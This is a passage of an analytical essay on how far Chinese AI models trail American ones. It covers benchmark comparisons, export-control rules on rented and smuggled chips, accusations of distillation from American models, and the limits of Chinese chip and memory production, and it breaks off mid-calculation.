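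The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a similar lag when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in mathematics, science, software, cyber security and abstract reasoning. It combined the results using a method from educational testing that estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulty together. V4 Pro was the strongest Chinese model CAISI had tested, but it was about eight months behind the frontier and performed much like GPT-5.

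DeepSeek's own results had suggested a lag of about two months, and the choice of tests explains most of the difference. V4 Pro nearly equalled OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in mathematics competitions. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, it scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78%, and on non-public abstract reasoning problems it scored 46% against 79%. Developers can prepare for public benchmarks, deliberately or not, so private ones are usually a better guide to what a model can do. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers the export controls, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results.

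In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 seemed to close the gap. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which produces what users see on a web page. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled his report on the model "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

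Kimi K3 did much worse on other tasks. It solved about 39% of the hardest research-level problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, while some American models solved close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI jointly tested its hacking ability and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In a second test, on 41 security flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, it never gained full control of the program, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. The institutes called these results preliminary, and the tests covered only cybersecurity.

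In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) used early results to estimate Kimi K3's score on Epoch AI's index at 155.5. That put the model about five months behind the American frontier, or six based on the two countries' trend lines. On another popular index, from the company Artificial Analysis, it was less than two months behind. The analyst considers that index a better measure of everyday usefulness than of general ability, because coding and agent tasks make up more than half of it.

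| Comparison | Period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese and best American models (Epoch AI) | 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average, range 4–14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI) | April 2026 | about 8 |
| Kimi K3, estimated Epoch AI score (scaling01) | July 2026 | 4.4–5.3, or 6.1 on trend |
| Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index (scaling01) | July 2026 | 1.2–1.6, or 2.9 on trend |

The lag may be getting shorter. UK AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The strongest of these models are mostly Chinese. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have been four months behind since January 2026. The American share of the world's compute grew in 2024 and 2025, so a shrinking lag is evidence against a tight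 link between compute and the quality of a country's best model.

The lags in the table, though, measure how long ago an American lab first reached the level a Chinese lab has now. China could take much longer to reach today's American level. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would equal Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its release. The same post suggests that American labs were withholding their strongest models, which would make the gap look smaller than it was. OpenAI did release GPT-6 Astra in September, and Epoch AI gave it a score of 167, more than 11 points above the estimate for Kimi K3, or about ten months of progress at the usual rate. Newer Chinese models have also appeared since July, so this difference doesn't measure the gap in autumn.

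Kimi K3 is also a weak example of efficiency replacing compute. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek V4, so Moonshot gained at least part of its advantage over other Chinese labs by building a larger model. The LessWrong post *On Kimi K3* adds that the model's preliminary score lies exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. The post attributes some, but far from all, of the model's ability to distillation from Claude.

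### One model or millions of users

Heim thinks people have the wrong expectations about the compute gap. In 2025 he predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, even though he believed the United States had about ten times as much compute. The prediction was slightly too bold, but his explanation of why such a gap is compatible with similar models has held up well.

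Heim compares AI chips to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make many different ones or supply a large market. American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, so a Chinese lab can come close to them in training by concentrating its compute there, but this leaves less for experiments and customers. If AI systems become something like remote employees, the number a country can employ will depend on how many chips it has to run them.

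A lab that halves the compute needed for each answer can serve twice as many users with the same chips. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheaper American model of similar ability, and found that V4 Pro cost less to use on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive across the seven. But American labs can adopt the same efficiency methods, and they have more chips to use them on.

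Fedasiuk thinks Chinese models have caught up, but he told the podcast Faster, Please! in August 2026 that running AI at scale still takes "tons of compute". He thinks the main question is who can build and install that compute around the world.

Heim's argument implies that the compute gap is a better guide to how much work a country's AI can do than to how good its best model will be in a given year. The scenarios mostly use it to predict the latter, for which it is a poor guide. If AI research becomes automated, however, the amount of work AI can do would also affect model quality, because a lab's next model would depend partly on how many AI researchers the lab can run.

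Heim also expected the controls to hurt Chinese training more as frontier models grew. This resembles Harithas's argument about a threshold.

### What the heads of Chinese labs say

Chinese AI developers mostly doubt that they can replace chips with talent. At the AGI Next summit in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%. Tang Jie of Zhipu warned that the gap might be widening. *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*, The Decoder's report on their remarks, says recent Chinese models suggest otherwise.

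Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who is now Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more hopeful. He thought China could realistically catch up in three to five years. But he named the lack of advanced chipmaking machines as the main technical obstacle, so even he did not expect researchers alone to make up for it. His career also shows how knowledge moves between labs.

Executives at the summit described American computing infrastructure as ten to a hundred times larger than China's. That gap is wider than most national estimates, perhaps because the executives had individual companies in mind. They said the shortage forced them to use their chips on current projects. If so, it mainly limits the speculative experiments that produce new methods, and a lab that can't run many of those will find it easier to adopt other labs' methods than to develop its own.

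The most detailed remarks are attributed to DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. They come from an investor meeting in May 2026 and leaked on 23 July, according to Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China's compute bottleneck* (2026). Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed them when the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported on the minutes. Fan and Li (2026) noted in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that Bloomberg had not verified them either. But the South China Morning Post had already reported in June that Liang had spoken to investors online the previous month. Fan and Li's sources also said that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round partly because the viral posts had frustrated him. The meeting therefore almost certainly took place, but the wording of the remarks remains uncertain.

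Zhang reports in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that Liang attributed every difference between China and the US in talent, models and applications to computing power. This is close to the scenario authors' position. It also suggests that talent depends partly on chips, since ambitious researchers have good reason to work where they have the computing power to test their ideas.

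Liang reportedly thought DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and had achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of their compute. The company had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. He said the largest American models used about 800 billion parameters at a time, roughly ten times as many as the best Chinese ones. DeepSeek could not afford to train a model of that size even if it spent all its new funding on compute.

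The figure of a twentieth probably refers only to compute for training or research, because Josh You estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 85 times DeepSeek's reported stock.

Lab leaders have reasons to emphasise the chip shortage. It gives them an excuse for trailing the Americans and an argument for more chips and subsidies. Liang was also raising money, some of which would pay for more compute. He had less to gain from telling investors that his lab was more than a year behind, a longer lag than the eight months CAISI measured.

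Liang's numbers also allow a rough test of the objection. By Scott Alexander's rule of thumb, a tenfold compute advantage gives a lead of one to two years, so a twentyfold one would put DeepSeek 16 to 31 months behind. Liang's estimate is at the low end of that range, and CAISI's is well below it. DeepSeek therefore seems to have made up for a good part of its missing compute. These figures don't show how much of this came from its own researchers and how much from what they learned from American models.

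## How much Chinese labs depend on American chips and models

How far a Chinese model trails the American frontier can't show whether efficiency has made up for a shortage of chips. A lab could be six months behind because it needs less compute than its rivals, or because it rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia and trained on an American model's outputs.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about what happens if China loses access to American chips and models. If Chinese labs keep up mainly through their own methods, they should slow down briefly and then stay about as far behind as before, an average of seven months. If they keep up mainly with American chips and model outputs, their flagship models should come late and the lag should grow towards what the compute gap implies. The labs that rented the most American chips should also fall furthest behind. Few people accept only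 one explanation. Anthropic, for example, credits both Chinese talent and evasion of the controls, so the disagreement is mostly about how much each contributes.

Nobody could test these predictions while Chinese labs' access was growing. The US government and the American labs both began to cut that access in autumn 2026.

### Where the chips come from

The Institute for Progress estimated in October 2026 that Chinese developers would be able to use about 4.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. The table uses the breakdown in Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026), and the shares are calculated from that breakdown.

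| Channel | H100-equivalents, end of 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made in China | 1.7 million | 38% |
| Remote access to data centres abroad | 1 million | 22% |
| Smuggled chips | 1 million | 22% |
| Legal imports | 0.85 million | 18% |

Hindustan Times reports the same institute's figures as nearly a quarter of China's compute from remote access and another fifth from smuggled chips. Either way, more than two-fifths comes through channels that Washington is trying to close. The institute also expected remote access to grow to 2.8 million H100-equivalents during 2027, of a total of 8.8 million. Rented chips would then supply over two-fifths of that year's growth. By the end of 2027, about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute would come from American chips, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Washington changed the rules a few weeks after the institute made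 its forecasts.

Rented chips matter more for training than their share of the total suggests, because they are in larger clusters than most domestic chips. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that remote access makes up a fifth of all Chinese compute in November 2026 but a third of the compute that could train the most advanced models. That third is about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, roughly what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. In April, ChinaTalk had put remote access at over a third of the total, but it has since built a new model, so the lower share doesn't necessarily mean that Chinese labs were renting less. Its new estimates, which it calls illustrative, imply a total of around six million H100-equivalents, well above the Institute for Progress's 4.6 million. The two sources' estimates differ much less for rented chips than for the rest.

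Three data centres in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites with likely Chinese tenants.

Smuggling is harder to measure. Epoch AI found evidence in indictments and press investigations that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, which allows for undetected cases, is 660,000, or about a third of China's compute at the time. The Institute for Progress's estimate of one million by the end of 2026 is compatible with this if smugglers moved about 340,000 more that year. Trade records offer some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, and Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Enforcement can evidently reduce this trade.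 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80% after Malaysia began requiring export permits. Some of the trade may have moved elsewhere.

If the American accusations are right, Chinese labs used these chips to build some of the models that people cite as proof of Chinese efficiency. The White House said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned chips in Thailand, according to Chris McGuire in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. China's embassy called the accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded, according to Heffernan. The practice may be wider. ChinaTalk cites an analysis in which Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese labs, which can get those chips only by renting or smuggling them.

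### From 16 times the compute to 13 months

The Institute for Progress also estimated how much distillation helps Chinese labs keep up. According to 80,000 Hours, the institute estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute, which alone should put Chinese models about 13 months behind, but they are only about six and a half months behind. The institute attributes the difference to distillation, which by this estimate closes about half of the gap and helps Chinese companies as much as having four times the chips would. Heffernan adds that the 16-to-1 ratio refers to training compute and that the institute measured capability on Epoch AI's index.

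*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes the method behind such an index. Like CAISI's, this method rates models and benchmarks together, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks.

Turning a compute ratio into months also requires a rate of progress. If each year of progress at the frontier is worth a *g*-fold increase in compute, counting both more chips and better algorithms, then

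expected lag in months = 12 × ln(compute ratio) / ln(*g*).

For a ratio of 16 to give 13 months, *g* must be about 13. The "four times the chips" figure follows from this, because half of the 13 months corresponds to the square root of 16, which is 4. It adds no evidence because it is the same result in different units.

The result is sensitive to the compute ratio. The table shows the result for other published ratios, with the institute's implied rate of progress and its observed lag of 6.5 months unchanged.

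| American advantage in compute | Expected lag | Left to explain |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 1 (Institute for Progress) | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 10 to 1 (Alexander) | 10.8 months | 4.3 months |
| 7 to 1 (Epoch AI, October 2026) | 9.1 months | 2.6 months |
| 5 to 1 (AI Futures Project) | 7.5 months | 1 month |

The lower ratios count all AI chips, not just training compute, so 16 to 1 may well be the most suitable of the four. But with Epoch AI's ratio of 7 to 1, the gap that distillation has to explain would be less than half as large.

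The rate of progress is just as uncertain. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a LessWrong post, drew disagreement over how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls. One commenter thinks threefold a year is too low but the post's estimates are too high. A lab stuck with a sixteenth of the leader's compute would need 30 months to catch up at threefold a year and eight months at sixtyfold. Some of the faster estimates also come from benchmark scores of cheap models, many of which were distilled from larger ones. Those estimates already include the effect of distillation, so using them to calculate a lag "without distillation" would count it twice.

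The biggest weakness of this argument is that it attributes everything the compute ratio doesn't explain to distillation. Chinese labs have made real improvements of their own. Chan told Congress about DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which reduces the computation and memory a model needs and which Zhipu (Z.ai) has adopted, and about a Moonshot design that handles very long texts much more efficiently. Labs also benefit from following others. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the examples of a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system, within seven months, and of several labs that followed OpenAI's first reasoning model within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. Epoch AI doubts that such spillovers are big enough to make up for the whole compute gap, but even a partial effect leaves less for distillation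 to explain.

Distillation's contribution could also be larger than the leftover, because it may be making up for other handicaps, such as a lack of money or less reliable domestic chips. "About half" is therefore a reasonable starting guess with a wide margin on both sides. The Institute for Progress is also an advocate in this dispute. Its *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* asks Congress and BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs the export controls, to close gaps in the chip rules, and asks several agencies to help companies counter distillation.

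### The quarrel over distillation

Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is over Chinese labs that use it to train on the outputs of American competitors without permission. Anthropic calls this "systematic industrial espionage" and says it produces near-frontier models at a fraction of the cost. The company cites two sources as evidence that Chinese experts know how much their country's labs rely on distillation. An article in a state-owned outlet described it as a "back door" for the labs, and a former ByteDance researcher said that labs use it to avoid investing in their own data.

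The accusations later became more specific. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic says that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, a VOA article by Lin, reports two further claims. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had disrupted efforts by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. OpenAI linked people associated with Moonshot to an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning, the working that a model produces before it answers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, lists distillation, industrial espionage and efforts to obtain chips as three ways China tries to get round the controls.

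Moonshot told Chinese media that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to its architecture, not from distillation. Several other leading Chinese labs also dispute that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

Outsiders can't easily check the accusations because the American companies hold the usage records. But Alibaba probably did use Claude heavily, since a false claim about 151 million messages would be reckless to publish. The message count doesn't measure how much Alibaba's models improved, and some of the messages may have been ordinary programming work.

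Jeffrey Ding lists Chinese labs' dependence on distillation among seven assumptions in Anthropic's paper that he considers unfounded. In a ChinAI footnote, he cites Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher, who argues that Anthropic's broad language could hurt AI development in the United States. American universities and small companies also train on the outputs of larger models, so a broad ban would affect them too. Ding also questions whether Anthropic should complain, since it had recently paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations that it pirated half a million books.

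Both objections have some force, but they concern the remedy and the accuser. A company with a poor record on copyright can still be right that others are copying it. Neither Ding's footnote nor the argument he takes from Lambert gives a reason to think Chinese models would be as good without American outputs. The LessWrong post about Kimi K3 is more useful on that question. It credited distillation with some but far from all of the model's ability, though this was also an outsider's estimate.

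### The rules of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS issued an interim rule on rented compute, which took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s, according to ChinaTalk. xAI's cluster in Memphis had more than a hundred times as many chips in the period CSIS studied, so the threshold allows small experiments but not training a frontier model or serving one widely. Lin reports from the bureau's guidance that some operators already providing such services need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. BIS will decide case by case and hasn't said what it will consider.

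The rule's effect depends heavily on how BIS applies it. Compute that a Chinese company uses only for commercial recommender systems, which rank and suggest content, needs no licence. DayOne runs the two largest Johor sites and earns 69% of its revenue from one customer, which ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. A generous interpretation could therefore exempt much of the supply. ChinaTalk also doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule, since a week later President Trump successfully pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang, who had stepped down as chief executive during a scandal over diverted chips.

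The rule is also flawed as a natural experiment because too many other things changed at the same time. The rule itself also tightened checks on chips that foreign factories make for Chinese designers, and TSMC and Samsung reportedly paused shipments to ByteDance and Baidu. In October, Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it had deployed technology to track its chips, which should make smuggling harder. If Chinese models fall behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell which of these measures caused it.

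### How much a cut should cost

ChinaTalk's title puts the gain from the rule at about six months. That figure is how much later Chinese labs will have a given amount of frontier compute than they would have had without the rule, and it doesn't measure the delay in their models' capabilities. For every additional tenth of China's rented compute that the rule actually stops, ChinaTalk expects a delay of a little over a month by the end of 2028.

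The setback in capability would be smaller, because algorithms keep improving while a lab waits for chips. The rate of progress implied by the Institute for Progress gives a rough way to convert lost compute into months of lag. Losing a third of the compute that can train frontier models would widen the American compute advantage by half, adding about two months to the lag. Losing all rented and smuggled chips, or 44% of the total supply, would add just under three months. A crackdown probably couldn't remove that much at first, since the smuggled chips already in China would stay there.

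If the institute's decomposition is right, ending distillation would set Chinese labs back by about six and a half months, far more than losing American chips would. Losing both would bring their lag to roughly 16 months, within the range of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic thinks America could secure by closing both channels. If distillation matters little, the same measures would leave the lag at about nine months.

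These calculations treat China as a single lab and assume that each loss is independent of the others. In practice, a company with few chips of its own could lose most of its training capacity at once. The losses also affect each other. Anthropic points out that a lab needs a minimum amount of compute to distil effectively, so losing rented chips could also make the outputs of American models less useful.

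### The first effects

Chinese companies reacted within weeks. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and updates would be late, according to Hindustan Times. Eddie Wu of Alibaba said his company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. Alibaba will increasingly train its Qwen models on chips from its own subsidiary. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are all thought to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips.

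Smaller labs are in a weaker position. Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek and MiniMax lose money and need to keep releasing new models to attract investors. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that its major releases, now about six months apart, could be more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas compute. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the model was behind schedule, according to a 26 November Reuters report that Lin cites. One of Reuters' sources thought the new restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

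The Zhipu delay is only weak evidence that Chinese labs depend on American chips. A model due in November should have been nearly finished when the rule took effect on the 19th, and existing providers had until February to get licences. Either the delay had other causes, or data centres had started turning Chinese customers away before they had to. There are some signs of the second explanation. According to ChinaTalk, Oracle dropped a deal with Tencent in early November after American officials raised concerns. Tencent would reportedly have rented 100,000 chips for five years. Bloomberg found that data centres in the region had spare capacity after the rules changed, according to Tom's Hardware.

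Tom's Hardware also published the most quoted forecast, a lag of up to nine months. The forecast starts from Mozilla's September estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind, with the gap widening to nine if defences against distillation hold Chinese labs back further. The article gives no basis for the nine-month figure. By the rough calculation above, losing rented and smuggled chips could cause a lag that large even if the defences had no effect.

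The same article reports that in late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points on Artificial Analysis's index and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. The rule can't have caused that gap, because Moonshot had trained its model before the rule existed. Artificial Analysis had also just changed its method, and Chinese models did somewhat worse on the tests it added.

### What 2027 could show

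The timing of any slowdown may help to show its cause. Chan told VOA that measures against distillation will hurt some labs first, because they affect post-training, the stage in which a developer refines a finished base model. Limits on remote compute mainly affect pretraining, the long training run that gives a new flagship its basic abilities. Weaker updates in early 2027 would therefore point to the measures against distillation, while late or disappointing flagships towards the end of the year would point to limited access to chips.

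Differences between companies should also help show how much Chinese labs depend on American chips. Paul Triolo told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than others on overseas data centres with Nvidia chips, while some developers train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese hardware. If Moonshot falls well behind DeepSeek, which has been adapting its models to Huawei's chips, the loss of rented compute is the likely reason. Zhipu's late model complicates this comparison because Zhipu has also worked with Huawei.

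The evidence for the efficiency side would be strongest if models that Chinese labs pretrained after February still lagged by only six or seven months on private tests in late 2027. That result would count for much less if BIS had granted most of the licences, or if Beijing had released the H200s in Hong Kong, which Hindustan Times mentions as a possible way to ease the shortage. A lag of around nine months would suggest that the chips mattered and that American outputs mattered less than the Institute for Progress thinks. A lag of more than a year would mean that the institute and Anthropic were broadly right about how much Chinese labs relied on American chips and models to stay close. The test works only if American labs keep releasing their best models, because a delay would make the lag look shorter than it is.

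Chan expects the gap to widen in the near term but thinks Chinese developers may become less vulnerable to American restrictions later. He thinks the real benchmark will be how well Chinese models perform once companies train them entirely on Chinese chips.

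## Whether Chinese-made chips can close the gap

If Washington cuts off rented and smuggled chips, Chinese labs will have to rely on what Chinese factories can make. AI Futures Project forecast that those factories would not supply enough to matter by 2027. If the United States kept enforcing its controls as loosely as in 2025, the group expected China to make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s. Strict enforcement, extended to key equipment and components, could push that back to the late 2030s.

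One objection is that this forecast overlooks how far China has already come. In *Innovation under Pressure* (American Affairs, 2026), Paul Triolo writes that the American strategy of blocking China at technological choke points has failed and that Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment are on the rise. The other objection is that export controls speed China up. Triolo calls them "rocket fuel" for Chinese toolmakers. Chan (2026) was more cautious in his April testimony to Congress, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, saying that the controls had slowed China's AI in the near term but might speed up its chip development later.

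The forecast could be correct even if both objections are right. China may have made great progress and still be far behind, and the controls may make China self-sufficient several years sooner, but not by 2027.

### Design

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, announced a schedule for its Ascend series in September 2025. Caixin Global's *Huawei Unveils Three-Year AI Chip Roadmap as Nvidia Faces Setbacks in China* (2025) lists two versions of the Ascend 950 for 2026, the 960 for late 2027 and the 970 for late 2028. A year later Huawei moved the 960 forward by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). The 970 is still due in 2028, so the series as a whole has not sped up.

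The 950 performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Huawei says the 960 will double the 950's performance, which would bring it roughly level with the H100. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips will trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Epoch seems to have used the old date for the 960, but the new date would shorten the lag by nine months at most, and only for that generation.

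The gap in speed between Nvidia's and Huawei's best chips had been narrowing. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that the best Western chip was three times as fast as the best Chinese one, compared with about ten times in 2018. Epoch AI now puts Nvidia's B300 at almost seven times the speed of Huawei's 950, and expects the gap to reach 17.5 times in 2027. Part of the change is because the older comparison used 16-bit arithmetic and the newer one uses 4-bit, which Nvidia's recent chips handle especially fast. But the 950 is also less powerful than Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, for manufacturing reasons.

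### Wafers and yield

A factory prints many copies of a circuit on a silicon disc, called a wafer, and cuts it into pieces called dies. The yield is the share of dies that work. Blablová and Rahman put the yield of SMIC, China's leading contract manufacturer, below 50% for 7-nanometre chips, compared with 90% at TSMC. Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, gets only one usable chip in five from its two main products, according to TechRadar's *This Chinese chip giant is boosting production*.

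Yield falls quickly as dies get bigger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects are spread at random with density *D*, a die of area *A* has a yield of about e^(−*DA*). In Epoch AI's example, a factory that gets a 70% yield on a 137 mm² phone chip would get only 12% on an 800 mm² die. At the same defect density, the yield would be 18% for the 910C's dies, which are about 665 mm² each, and 35% for the 950's, which are about 400 mm². The 70% is an assumption, so the ratio between these yields is more informative than the yields themselves. By shrinking its dies, Huawei gets about twice as much working silicon from each wafer, but the chip is weaker.

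Huawei could use large dies in the 910C because many of them came from Taiwan. McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. He suspects that SMIC made few or none of the dies in Huawei's earlier AI chips. Those chips are therefore weak evidence of what Chinese factories could do, and the 950 is a better test.

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives what it calls a conservative estimate that SMIC's capacity will grow from 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Triolo thinks the national total could approach 100,000 by the end of 2026, including factories owned by Huawei and by Hua Hong, SMIC's main domestic competitor. Huawei is building its own complex in Shenzhen and might eventually move most of its advanced production there. Triolo reports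 that this has caused friction, because Huawei recruits aggressively and has the planning ministry's backing, while the industry ministry worries that Huawei has too much influence.

Triolo cites a calculation that 100,000 wafers with 30 good dies each would yield three million AI chips a year, which he treats as an upper limit. But 100,000 wafers is one month's output at the capacity he describes, so a full year would give 36 million dies. SemiAnalysis thinks SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made nothing else. SMIC also has to make phone processors and chips for Huawei's competitors, but the Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would need only about a tenth of the dies from 60,000 wafers a month.

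Chan told Congress that fabrication was China's main bottleneck in the near term. On these numbers, the shortage of memory looks more serious.

### Lithography

SMIC prints its circuits with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older technology than EUV. To make finer lines than these machines can print in one pass, it exposes the same layer several times, which takes longer and lowers the yield.

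SMIC has done better than many people expected. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) describes a teardown of a Huawei phone chip made with SMIC's newest process, N+3. The chip's finest metal lines are about 10% closer together than those in Intel's latest processors. The SemiAnalysis engineers who took it apart call that comparison true but incomplete. Overall, N+3 packs transistors about as densely as N6, an improved version of TSMC's 7-nanometre process. The teardown still answers a doubt Triolo raised in early 2026, when rumours in China held that SMIC's supposed 5-nanometre chips had really come from TSMC.

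TSMC can fit about twice as many transistors into a given area as SMIC. Epoch AI puts the density of SMIC's N+3 process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. SMIC's next process should increase density by about 20%, but TSMC is advancing too, and Epoch AI expects it to keep its twofold advantage through 2030.

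China is also trying to build its own lithography machines. Chan reports that SMIC has begun testing a Chinese DUV machine from a company linked to Huawei. Neither he nor Epoch AI expects the EUV prototype in Shenzhen to lead to commercial production soon, and Epoch AI thinks that probably won't happen until after 2030.

### Memory

An AI chip has to fetch data constantly, and sits idle when the data arrive too slowly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) delivers data faster by placing stacks of memory dies beside the processor. The leading suppliers are SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. The United States restricted sales of HBM to China in December 2024, but by then Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million stacks. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026.

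The table shows how Epoch AI thinks Huawei found enough memory for 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory than HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Fewer than one in six of these chips contain Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei designed the 950 around the HBM shortage, with separate versions for the two stages of answering a question. The 950PR processes the prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic but less memory traffic. The 950DT has the scarce HBM because it generates the answer, and that requires repeatedly reading the model's parameters from memory.

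CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is the best evidence that the scenarios might underrate Chinese factories. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT was starting 5,000 wafers a month for HBM in late 2025, and expects that to rise to 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 by 2028, a twentyfold increase in three years. Epoch AI uses these figures. Triolo is more cautious about quality. He expects CXMT to make mostly older types of HBM in 2026, with a limited start on HBM3.

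More Chinese-made memory wouldn't close the gap, because Nvidia's chips are improving at the same time. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, and does 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte. Together, these give Nvidia an advantage of about 200 to 1 in computing power. By 2028 its advantage in memory falls to 11 times, but its advantage per gigabyte rises to nine times, which leaves a gap of about 100 to 1.

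The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that Huawei has already raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, blaming a shortage of components. A faster design doesn't help much if Huawei can't get the parts, and the shortage is also a reason to be careful about the earlier date for the 960.

### Many weak chips in place of a few strong ones

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 of its 910C chips into one system, while Nvidia's standard rack joins 72 chips. According to Blablová and Rahman's table, a CloudMatrix performs about 1.8 times as many 16-bit operations per second as a rack of Nvidia B200s, based on the chips' rated speeds. But it uses more than five times as many chips, which together draw 3.7 times as much power.

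Huawei's CloudMatrix came out shortly after *AI 2027*, and readers asked whether it undermined the forecast. AI Futures Project replied that the system needed about twice as much silicon and memory as Nvidia's for the same performance, which might double the manufacturing cost. CloudMatrix used Taiwanese dies and Korean memory, and the penalty could grow once Huawei had to use Chinese parts. An *AI 2027* co-author later repeated that CloudMatrix was about half as cost-efficient as the systems American companies could buy, and added that those companies also spent several times as much as China. If China spends a quarter as much and pays twice as much per unit of performance, it adds one-eighth as much compute as American companies do.

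Suppose a Chinese company wants to use 910Cs to match a cluster of 100,000 B200s. Each B200 performs 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second and draws 1,000 watts, while each 910C performs 752 trillion and draws 700 watts.

- Chips: 100,000 × 2,250 / 752 = about 299,000.
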